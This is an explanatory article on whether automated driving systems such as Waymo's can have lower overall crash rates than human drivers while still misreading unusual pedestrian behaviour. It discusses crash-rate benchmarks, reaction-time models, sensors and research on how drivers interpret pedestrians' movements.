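# Can self-driving cars be safer than human drivers overall and still misread unusual pedestrian behaviour?

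## What does it mean to call a self-driving car safer than a human driver?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by a computer that uses cameras, radar and other sensors. Advocates expect such cars to reduce crashes because software reacts quickly and cannot get tired or drunk. Sceptics argue that an attentive driver can often tell from a pedestrian's glance or half-step what they are about to do, and that software may not manage this. Both could be right in principle, since a car could crash less than people do overall and still be worse than people at understanding a pedestrian who behaves unusually. Whether this is true of real cars depends on which cars the claim covers, how "safer" is measured, and what exactly goes wrong when a car misreads someone.

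### The levels of automation

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, following the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, but the driver has to keep watching the road because there are events the feature is "not capable of recognizing or responding to" (SAE International, 2021). At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system itself has to bring the car to a stable stop. A Level 5 system would have the same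 ability on any road where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

Only Level 4 cars clearly test whether software can interpret people's behaviour. In a Level 2 car, a human is still supposed to watch for pedestrians, so the car's crash record reflects both the driver and the software. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, notes that drivers' attention flags because supervising is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. According to IIHS, Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist. So although SAE International applies the term "automated driving system" (ADS) to Levels 3 to 5, an ADS on a public road today is nearly always Level 4.

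An ADS "does all the driving" only within its operating conditions, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds for which its makers designed it (engineers say "operational design domain"). Even then, people may provide remote assistance, in which a person provides information the vehicle needs or suggests a path without driving it moment to moment. Waymo's cars in California stopped for such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

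Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. By September 2026 it had opened its service to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and that month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to Hubbard. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. Its competitor Zoox is at an earlier stage. It was offering free rides in San Francisco in September (TechSpot, 2026, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*), and in November it began driving in Santa Monica with its own employees as passengers (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Tesla and several Chinese companies are also in the business.

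### Driving in four steps

Any driver, human or machine, has to sense the people and objects around the car, predict what they will do next, plan a response and act on the plan. SAE International's similar list of driving subtasks includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing and executing responses, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed. Prediction has no separate entry, though planning a manoeuvre seems to require it. The list also includes making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures.

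A car travelling at 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres a second, would reach a man standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead in roughly three and a half seconds.

First, the cameras and radar (and on many vehicles lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) return readings, and software groups some of them into one object, labels it a pedestrian, and tracks its position and speed. The man's speed is zero, which reveals very little about what he will do next. He may be waiting for a gap in traffic or for a taxi, or he may be reading a message and have no interest in the road.

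The software has to fill that gap with prediction. It can estimate the probability that he will cross, which engineers call intention prediction. It can also forecast where he will be over the next few seconds (trajectory prediction), usually as several possible paths with a probability for each.

The planner uses the forecast to choose a speed and a path. The car needs about 21 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 9 metres if it brakes hard, at 7. Ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect, the car can hold its speed for about 1.7 seconds and still stop gently before it reaches the man. After about 2.8 seconds, even hard braking comes too late. Early in this period, the planner does not need a definite prediction of what he will do, and the car can slow slightly to give him more time to show his intentions.

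Then the car acts by sending commands to the brakes and steering. The man may see it slow down and take that as an invitation, which changes what he does, so the system repeats all four steps many times a second.

### Three ways to get a person wrong

Arguments about self-driving cars often fail to distinguish three errors that could happen here. The system may fail to detect the man, either because something such as a parked van blocks its view (occlusion) or because the sensors or software miss him in plain view. It may detect an object at the kerb but misclassify it, for example as a signpost, and then predict its movements on that basis. Or it may misread him, which means that it detects him and correctly classifies him as a pedestrian but misjudges what he intends, what he will do or what he is asking for.

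People are supposed to be less prone than machines to misreading pedestrians. That advantage has no obvious bearing on detection, where a car with sensors on every side might well do better than a person. But it is difficult for outsiders to sort real crashes into the three kinds, partly because the operators write the narratives in the federal crash files, as Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

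A misreading can also happen without a collision. If the man waves the car through and it stays put because the software still gives a high probability that he will step out, the system has misread him, but the result is a delay. Collisions can also happen without a misreading, such as when somebody appears from behind a van too close for the car to stop in time. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, suggest that automated vehicles may struggle to recognise pedestrians' intentions, which could lead to either emergency braking or an accident. They offer this as a possible explanation for some of their results, but their accident data don't measure it directly. A database of accidents would also leave out every misreading that ended in a needless stop.

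### What counts as unusual behaviour

Most people on foot near traffic wait at the kerb or cross at a steady pace where drivers expect them. "Unusual pedestrian behaviour" loosely means departures from this. For example, a child may run out from behind a parked car, or someone may step off the kerb, stop and step back. A pedestrian with the right of way may wave a car through. A police officer or construction worker may direct traffic by hand, perhaps against the signal. Someone may walk along the roadway instead of across it, or lie on the ground, hurt or asleep. A crowd leaving a stadium may cross together, regardless of the light.

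"Unusual" doesn't quite fit some of these examples, since city drivers see pedestrians hesitate every day. The examples also differ in what makes them hard. The running child is hard mostly because she is hidden at first and leaves little time to react. Once she is in view, her behaviour is unambiguous and what matters is how soon the car brakes. She is therefore a poor example of a situation that calls for social insight, though a careful driver may slow down beforehand near a school or an ice-cream van. A person lying on the ground has an unfamiliar outline, so a car seems more likely to fail to detect or classify them correctly.

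With hesitation, waving and hand signals, most of the difficulty is in interpreting the person. A pedestrian who waves a car through may be standing just as still as one who is waiting for it to stop, so the car has to tell them apart by the hand and face rather than by position and speed. An officer directing traffic is giving an instruction, which a forecast of where the officer will walk would not capture. Someone walking along the road is easier to predict from moment to moment but may turn across the lane without warning. In a crowd, some people hide others, and whether one person crosses depends on whether the people nearby do.

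### Crash rates and the human benchmark

Developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) observes, so they can reduce a self-driving car's risk to a tolerable level but never eliminate it. "Safer" is therefore a more useful word than "safe", but it requires a unit of measurement and something to compare with.

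Safety is usually measured by the crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, normally in millions of miles. A count of crashes alone would mislead, since a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car drives better. Waymo reports on its safety page 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) up to June 2026. Few other operators publish their mileage, and without it outsiders can count a company's crashes but cannot calculate its crash rate. For now, the claim that self-driving cars are safer than people therefore applies mainly to Waymo.

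The rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. California's regulator counts any contact, however minor, and Hubbard uses that definition to give Waymo 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's own figure for crashes in which anyone reported an injury is 0.67 per million miles. The periods and places differ, but the definition must account for most of the ninefold gap. IIHS ran into the same problem with reports under the Standing General Order, the 2021 order that requires companies to report ADS crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. IIHS researchers looked at 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and judged that an ordinary person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police.

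Police records, by contrast, undercount human drivers' crashes. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS. That would make the true number of injury crashes about one and a half times the police figure. Waymo applies a correction of roughly this size when it compares injury crashes, but not when it compares serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments.

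Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An ADS company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 makes the company look nearly twice as bad as it is.

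The human benchmark used for comparison is the crash rate of human drivers in the same area. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, built theirs from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. Waymo restricts the benchmark to passenger vehicles on the types of road where its cars operate, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Neither the Waymo data nor the benchmark includes much driving in snow.

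That benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo includes them to measure the effect of its cars on the status quo, and the choice seems right for that purpose. A crash rate for sober drivers alone would also require an estimate of the miles they drive, which is hard to get. But the skill at reading pedestrians that people attribute to human drivers is that of attentive drivers, and beating the benchmark does not show that an ADS outperforms attentive drivers. To make that comparison, Waymo uses a computed model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). It applies the model to collision avoidance rather than to crash rates.

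### Safer in total, worse in places

Engineers have a name for being safer than a human driver: positive risk balance. One industry definition, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces, includes "fewer crashes on average compared to an average human driver". The words "on average" matter a good deal here. Divide driving into situations, such as following another car, turning at a junction or passing someone at the kerb. Let $f_s$ be the share of miles in situation $s$, and $r_s$ the number of crashes per million miles in that situation. The overall rate is then

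$$R = \sum_s f_s \, r_s$$

and an ADS is safer overall if its $R$ is below the benchmark's. Nothing in this condition requires every $r_s$ to be lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers crash 4 times per million miles, including 0.1 crashes in encounters with people who behave unusually. An ADS halves all the other crashes, from 3.9 to 1.95, but triples those in the unusual encounters, from 0.1 to 0.3. Its total is 2.25 crashes per million miles, 44% below the human rate. It would lose this advantage only if it crashed more than twenty times as often as human drivers in those encounters. A low total therefore doesn't show that a car reads people well.

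Actual results also appear uneven. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo across four cities but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that ADS accidents were less likely than human ones in most of the situations they matched, but the odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high while turning. These odds compare accidents without accounting for mileage, so driving more at dusk could raise a fleet's figure. Jang compared the mix of crash types and found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang says the two turning results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different designs and Abdel-Aty and Ding also included Level 2 vehicles. A crash type's share can also rise while its number falls. If all crashes fall by half and those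 with pedestrians fall by a third, pedestrian crashes make up a larger share of the total.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) say that a risk target should include more than a lower overall fatality rate. It should also account for injuries, operating conditions, and how the risk is distributed, including whether pedestrians and other vulnerable road users bear more of it.

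## Which parts of driving do machines do better, and by how much?

Advocates say software reacts faster than people, never stops paying attention and drives more consistently. The claim about attention is the easiest to defend. There is decent evidence that Waymo's cars react faster than people, though the gain looks modest when the human driver is alert. The claim about consistency needs the most qualification.

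### Reaction speed and stopping distance

An emergency stop has two stages. Between the moment a hazard appears and the moment the brakes take hold, the car keeps its speed $v$. A delay of $t$ therefore costs it

$$\text{reaction distance} = v \times t$$

After that the car slows at a steady rate $a$. If it reaches the pedestrian after braking over a distance $d$, its speed on impact follows from

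$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v^2 - 2ad$$

Under steady braking, each metre takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, so the car still has 71% of its original speed halfway through its braking distance. A car that starts braking late can reach the pedestrian before the final metres of that distance, where it would have lost the most speed.

Published reaction times vary a lot. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), which compares human and driverless racing, reports that a driverless racing car's software takes 0.277 seconds from sensing to action, and gives 0.6 to 0.7 seconds as typical for people driving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has two models of a "competent and careful" driver, and one of them is slower, taking 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 to start braking, according to *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*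 (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres a second), and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared once it reacts.

| Delay | Distance before braking | Distance to a full stop | At the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.277 s (driverless racing car) | 3.1 m | 12.0 m | stops 3 m short |
| 0.65 s (typical driver) | 7.3 m | 16.2 m | hits at 9 mph |
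| 1.15 s (UN regulation's driver) | 12.9 m | 21.8 m | hits at 22 mph |

The machine's advantage depends as much on the human delay chosen for comparison as on the machine. Its faster reaction turns a 9 mph collision into a near miss when compared with the typical driver, and prevents a collision at almost full speed when compared with the driver assumed in the regulation. The machine's delay is also uncertain because the figure comes from a racing circuit, which is far less busy than a city street, and a robotaxi's delay may well be longer.

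A computer does not guarantee a short delay either. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested how ten ordinary cars braked on their own when a pedestrian dummy came out from behind a fence. The median time from the dummy being half visible to full braking was 1.17 seconds. The driver assumed in the UN regulation would need about 1.75 seconds, including 0.6 seconds for the brakes to build up, so the cars were still faster, but by less than the table shows. These were driver-assistance systems, which may delay braking to give the driver a chance to act, whereas an ADS has no driver to wait for.

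### Why people have no fixed reaction time

In 2000, the psychologist Marc Green proposed influential estimates of drivers' reaction times: about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected but common ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 for something that suddenly intrudes. Reaction time depends heavily on the situation, though such figures treat it as a property of the driver. In experiments where the car ahead brakes, average reaction times have ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explains 88% of that variation. When the gap is short, the car ahead grows quickly in the driver's view, so the danger is soon obvious.

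It can also be hard to decide when to start timing a driver's reaction. A driver who expects the car ahead to stop at a red light has no reason to react when its brake lights come on. A driver on a main road may watch a car approach from a side street for several seconds before it becomes clear that the car won't give way. In head-on conflicts, people often see the danger and wait to see whether the other driver will correct course before acting, a pattern that *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) calls "stimulus–wait–response". Counting the wait as slowness would be a mistake, because swerving at once could put the car in the other driver's path as they return to their lane.

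*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops an alternative that measures reaction time from the first surprising evidence. The driver has a belief about what the other road user will do, evidence against it builds up, and the driver acts when the new belief is strong enough. How fast someone reacts then depends on what they expected. A driver who already suspects that a man at the kerb will step out has less to revise when he does, and may already have slowed down. Reaction speed therefore depends partly on skill at reading people, and a car that misreads a pedestrian could lose some of the time its fast electronics save.

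### How the attentive-driver model works

Waymo built its attentive-driver model, NIEON, on this idea. For each type of conflict, Waymo's researchers write down what a driver would normally expect ("the car ahead will keep going") and the surprising alternative ("the car ahead is braking hard"). An analyst then watches a video of a real conflict and marks when evidence against the expectation first becomes visible and when it becomes conclusive. The researchers call the time between the two marks the ramp-up time.

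They first fitted the model to rear-end conflicts from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in their everyday driving. From 36 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road, they obtained

$$T = 0.63 + 0.47R$$

where $T$ is the response time in seconds and $R$ the ramp-up time. If the evidence becomes conclusive in half a second, the model responds after 0.87 seconds. If it takes two seconds, the model responds after 1.57. Green's 1.25 seconds would be too slow in one case and too quick in the other.

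Ramp-up time correlated fairly loosely with response time (0.55), accounting for about 30% of the variation among these drivers. The model still uses a single predicted time for each scenario, so it represents a typical attentive driver and leaves out the variation between quick and slow drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022) that Waymo has fitted further versions to other types of conflict, but they do not publish those equations.

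Once it responds, the model brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, a figure taken from human crashes and near-crashes. Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) says that Waymo counts the best of the three outcomes. A real driver has to pick one without knowing how it will end, so this part of the model makes human drivers look better than they are.

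### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, used the model to estimate what an attentive driver and Waymo's software would each have done in real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police records, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who would simulate them or why. The researchers then excluded vehicles and roads that did not suit the software, including roads with speed limits above 45 mph. In the remaining 72 crashes, they replaced one driver at a time with the software, for a total of 91 simulated cases.

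In 52 of these cases, the original driver had started the conflict by doing something surprising, such as failing to give way. The software avoided all 52 crashes by not doing the same thing. In the other 39, the driver had to respond to somebody else. In three of those, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the software could not prevent the crash. It avoided 20 of the 39 through ordinary driving, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing early, without any emergency manoeuvre.

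In the remaining 16 emergencies, where reaction speed could make a difference, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the attentive-driver model avoided 10. Waymo cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model cut it by 84%. The whole difference came from junctions, where other vehicles turned left across the car's path. Waymo avoided five of the nine junction collisions and the model avoided three, mainly because the software responded earlier. In three of the six collisions the model failed to avoid, it had not begun to brake or swerve by the time of impact.

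In the seven emergencies that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts, both avoided every collision. The study therefore found no difference between machines and attentive people in the cases involving pedestrians, although it is often a starting point for the claim that machines react better. With so few cases, it was unlikely to detect a small difference.

Two extra collisions avoided out of 16 is weak evidence for a general claim, and the simulation was the company's own. It had no surrounding traffic and used one reconstruction of each crash, although the records were sometimes sparse. Every crash had originally involved only human drivers, so the test left out any new kinds of crash that software might cause. The researchers also did not simulate failures of individual components. They did make the test harder for their system by running every part of the software at its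 95th-percentile delay, though all the parts would rarely be that slow at once. They do not give the total delay in seconds.

The most important limit of the comparison is that the attentive-driver model takes over only once the conflict has begun, at the speed and position Waymo's software has chosen. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly to begin with. The safety researcher Philip Koopman makes a related point in Axios' *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. The Chandler results partly support his point, since ordinary driving prevented 20 collisions and emergency manoeuvres prevented 12. Waymo claims in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that an attentive driver would have hit a child in Santa Monica at 14 mph, whereas its car had slowed to under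 6 mph. That claim presumably also takes the approach speed as given.

Waymo has since replaced the software version tested in this work, which Scanlon and colleagues published through SAE International in April 2026 with the same figures. Waymo still uses the method, though. As Kusano and colleagues describe, its software must match or beat the attentive-driver model across groups of simulated conflicts, sorted by the type of conflict and the other party involved. The software does not have to do so in every case, and the results cannot give a crash rate because Waymo does not weight the cases by how often they occur on the road. Other researchers are trying to remove hand-labelling from such benchmarks. For instance, *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* (Liu, Engström and Markkula, 2025) presents a method for automatically detecting when a driver began to brake.

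Models of human drivers used as benchmarks can react later or earlier than real drivers do. Olleja and colleagues tested the UN regulation's two driver models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a crash. The other braked much earlier than they did. The sample favours the real drivers, because those who reacted too late would mostly have crashed and so been left out. Even so, an ADS could do better than one of these "competent and careful" driver models and worse than the other in the same conflict.

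None of these results applies to self-driving software in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that many researchers use. It passed 6 of 14 simulated driving tests, and in simulated town traffic it crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It hit no pedestrians in 50 test cases at marked crossings, but collided in 79% of the 33 cases where someone crossed elsewhere. The researchers say the system may not match commercial ones such as Waymo's, but their results show that a system with a fast computer and good sensors can still drive very badly.

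### Attention

The case for machines is simpler when the human driver is not alert. In NHTSA's figures for 2023, about 30% of US road deaths were in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, 29% were in crashes involving speeding, 8% distraction and under 2% drowsiness. The categories overlap, since a drunk driver may also be speeding, so adding them would overstate the total. The figures for distraction and drowsiness are probably too low, because police can test for alcohol but often have to rely on a driver's own account of having looked at a phone or nodded off.

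To choose cases for their model, Waymo's researchers examined 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They excluded 14 because the driver was looking away from the road, one because the driver was drowsy, and five because the driver never responded. Reacting a few tenths of a second faster than an alert driver is a small gain compared with avoiding these failures.

An ADS cannot get drunk, sleepy or distracted by a phone. It may still drive too fast for the conditions, but its developers can program it to keep to the posted limit. The number of deaths this would prevent is less certain than the percentages suggest, because a drunk driver's involvement in a crash does not prove that a sober one would have avoided it. An ADS also replaces only one of the drivers, so a drunk driver in another car could still hit it, although it might get out of the way sooner than a human would.

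### What the sensors can and cannot see

A human driver sees sharply only in a small area at the centre of vision and has to turn to check behind. A typical robotaxi has sensors facing in every direction and processes their data continuously, so it can track a cyclist coming up behind and a pedestrian in front at the same time.

Most ADS companies combine three types of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, which the car needs for traffic lights, brake lights and hand signals, but they are less reliable in darkness and low sun. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night and measures the shape and distance of objects precisely, but heavy rain, fog and spray scatter its pulses. Radar works better in bad weather and directly measures how fast something is approaching or receding, but it gives a coarse picture, and a pedestrian reflects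 much less of its signal than a car does. When one sensor performs poorly, software can rely more on the others, though fog at night degrades both cameras and lidar.

None of the car's sensors can see through a parked van. Sensors on the roof may see over a low car that would block a driver's view, and a car that detects the first few centimetres of a person emerging can start braking sooner. But until part of the person is visible, the automated driving system, like a human driver, has to decide how fast to pass a place where somebody might be hidden.

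Good sensor coverage does not guarantee that a car will detect a pedestrian. The motoring organisation AAA warns that pedestrian emergency braking may still have trouble in low light and with the high-visibility clothing that road workers and emergency crews wear. These driver-assistance systems have simpler sensors than robotaxis, so robotaxis may not have the same trouble. If they do, trouble with high-visibility clothing would be a particular concern, because the people wearing it often direct traffic by hand.

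### Where machines are not constant

Software seems to vary less than people in routine driving. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared how hard vehicles had to brake behind one another and found a wider spread among human drivers than among automated vehicles. But Waymo's cars behaved differently from Lyft's, and braked less harshly when following human drivers, so consistency within one company's fleet does not extend to self-driving cars as a group.

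The same car can respond differently to the same event. In Taylor's tests, a Tesla approaching the dummy at 20 mph from the same side took between 0.91 and 1.43 seconds to reach full braking. Eight of the ten cars braked on every run. The Land Rover braked on 79% of its runs and the Volkswagen on 53%, though Taylor tested only one car of each model and suggests that a problem such as a badly calibrated camera could have been the cause. An ADS should do better, but its delay can vary too. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme delays could affect safety and that their simulation did not cover them.

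False braking is harder to eliminate because it comes from the same setting that makes a car quick to react. Developers have to choose how much evidence of danger is enough for the car to brake. If they set the threshold low, the car will react sooner to a child running out, but it will also brake for people who were never going to leave the pavement. Each needless stop risks a collision from behind. The same system can also be too cautious in one situation and too slow in another. Autoware over-reacted to vehicles cutting in front of it in 81% of Liu and colleagues' test cases, but it collided with most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing.

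A company may also update the software across its whole fleet overnight, and the new version can improve some behaviour while making something else worse. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo has to repeat its simulated tests within several weeks of choosing a new candidate version. A crash record built up over several years therefore covers different versions of the software, and the latest may be better or worse than the average.

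The cars in a fleet also share their faults. Suppose a flaw causes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 miles. A person with that flaw who drives 12,000 miles a year would make the mistake about once every eight years. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would make it four times a day. The rate per mile is the same, but the fleet's mistakes happen close together and may all endanger the same kind of person. But the repeated mistakes are easier to spot, and a successful repair reaches every car, whereas people have to be trained individually.

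A company can find a fault and still fail to fix it at the first attempt. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, and the company issued a voluntary software recall in December 2025. Two federal agencies, including the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened investigations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, after the recall, while students were boarding.

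## How do human drivers read pedestrians, and how well?

A driver approaching someone at the kerb can see a few seconds of ordinary body movement and clues in the street about where that person wants to go. Both are informative, but it is harder to say how well drivers use them, because most experiments test people watching videos, and their scores range from roughly chance to nearly 90% correct.

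### What the body gives away

Walking speed is the most reliable cue to whether a pedestrian will cross, but it comes late. People approaching a road usually keep a steady pace, slow down near the kerb while they judge the traffic, and then either speed up to cross or slow further to wait. Drivers can infer very little from the first slowing, since people do it whether they go on to cross or wait.

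Theisen, Bergen and colleagues (2025), in *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, measured how early pedestrians' movements show whether they will cross ahead of a car or wait. They had 36 people on a treadmill in virtual reality each cross 40 two-lane roads, nearly always with one approaching car that did not react to them. They scored each cue by how well it separated crossings ahead of the car from those where the person waited, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect split. Walking speed scored 0.64 over roughly the first three seconds in which people could see the car. It reached 0.99 around the moment they stepped off the kerb, which would be too late to help a driver much.

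Head movements gave earlier warning, scoring 0.71 over the same three seconds. People who were going to cross spotted the car and then quickly checked the other direction, whereas people who were going to wait kept watching the car. So a pedestrian who sees a car and then turns away isn't necessarily ignoring it. The advantage of head movements over walking speed was modest, and it wasn't statistically significant under some ways of smoothing the data. The experiment included no drivers, so it shows what drivers could learn from head movements, but not whether they do.

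Someone standing still gives much less warning before starting to walk. Theisen and colleagues describe a motion-tracking study in which people's heads and shoulders began to move forward about 0.8 seconds before the foot did, hips about 0.6 seconds before and knees about 0.3. At 25 mph a car travels 9 metres in 0.8 seconds, about the distance it needs to stop once it is braking hard.

Where pedestrians stand and which way they face can help drivers judge what they will do before they move. *Visual attention and its intimate links to spatial cognition* notes that pedestrians who stand beyond the kerb are often signalling to approaching traffic that they mean to cross. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example that someone who does not want to cross may turn slightly away from the crossing. A hand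 gesture can be clearer than either, but a raised palm might mean "stop", "thank you" or "hello" to a friend across the road, and the driver has to work out which.

### What the street adds

A pedestrian's age changes what the other cues mean. A child who pauses at the kerb may not have noticed the car, and an elderly man who has started to cross will need longer to clear the lane. People in a group may follow whoever goes first without checking the traffic themselves. A ball rolling into the road suggests that a child is about to follow it. A driver passing a school gate at the end of the day, or a bar at closing time, has reason to expect people to step into the road, even if no one has moved yet.

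One way to see how much the setting can matter is to treat the driver's judgement as a calculation of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{cross} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{wait} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{cross})}{P(\text{wait})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{cross})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wait})}$$

The first term on the right is what the driver expects before seeing the cue, and the second is how much more common the cue is among people who cross than among those who don't. Suppose a certain glance is three times as common among people who are about to cross. On a stretch of road where one person in ten at the kerb steps out ahead of a car, the glance raises the odds of crossing from 1:9 to 1:3, or a 25% chance. Outside a school where half of them step out, the same glance raises the chance to 75%. A driver who knows the street may well act on odds like these without calculating them.

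### What the pedestrian wants and knows

People seem to use several body cues at once and can manage without any particular one. In an earlier study that Theisen and colleagues cite, observers watched videos of real traffic and said what they had used to judge whether someone would cross. Head movements accounted for 28% of their comments, more than walking (24%) or the surrounding traffic (16%). Yet when Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, masked parts of such videos, hiding only the head or only the legs did not significantly increase errors. Errors rose only when viewers could see nothing of the pedestrian but their path. Observers evidently get information from the body that they can't get from its position, even if they are wrong about which part they need.

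Drivers also have to consider what the pedestrian knows. A woman walking briskly towards the kerb may be about to cross in front of the car because she thinks she has time, or because she hasn't seen it. The movement is the same, but in the second case she won't hurry if the gap turns out to be too short. Psychologists call this ability to work out what other people want and believe, including when they are mistaken, "theory of mind". Schmidt and Färber found that people make one such mistake when deciding whether to cross ahead of a car, because they rely on how far away it is rather than how soon it will arrive. A driver going unusually fast should therefore expect people to step into gaps that are too short.

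Pedestrians also try to read drivers, so a driver's behaviour affects what the pedestrian does next. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*, built a computer model of these interactions. Its simulated road users perceive each other imperfectly, infer each other's intentions, weigh the likely results of their options, and act once they have built up enough evidence. Versions of the model without some of these abilities could not reproduce several behaviours seen in real traffic. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, which covers encounters between drivers, likewise concludes that simple models of rational choice are not enough.

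This is decent evidence that human road users do something more elaborate than extrapolating paths. It doesn't show that they do it accurately, because a model can explain people's mistakes as well as their successes. Every step in the model is a computation, so it gives no reason to think that only people could do it.

### How rarely people signal

Drivers and pedestrians rarely signal to each other deliberately. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, sent observers to six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. One observer watched a pedestrian about to cross, another watched the approaching driver, and they recorded movements, glances, gestures, horns and lights. In 701 encounters, no driver sounded the horn and two flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. But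 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, and on average across the sites about 80% slowed down or stopped before crossing.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, had found much the same at a marked crossing, where 96% of pedestrians and all of the drivers made no explicit gesture. They concluded that the main signal is the vehicle's motion. Pedestrians can tell whether a car is giving way by whether it slows early or holds its speed.

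Official advice in several places tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing, and most people say they do. *Eye Contact between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is possible by showing people photographs of a car with a driver inside, at various distances and in different light. More than 90% could not tell where the driver was looking from 15 metres away, or see the driver at all from 30. A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, so a pedestrian who waited to see the driver's eyes would usually miss the chance to cross. AlAdawy and colleagues estimate that over 99% of pedestrians on a 25 mph road start crossing before they could see the driver's eyes.

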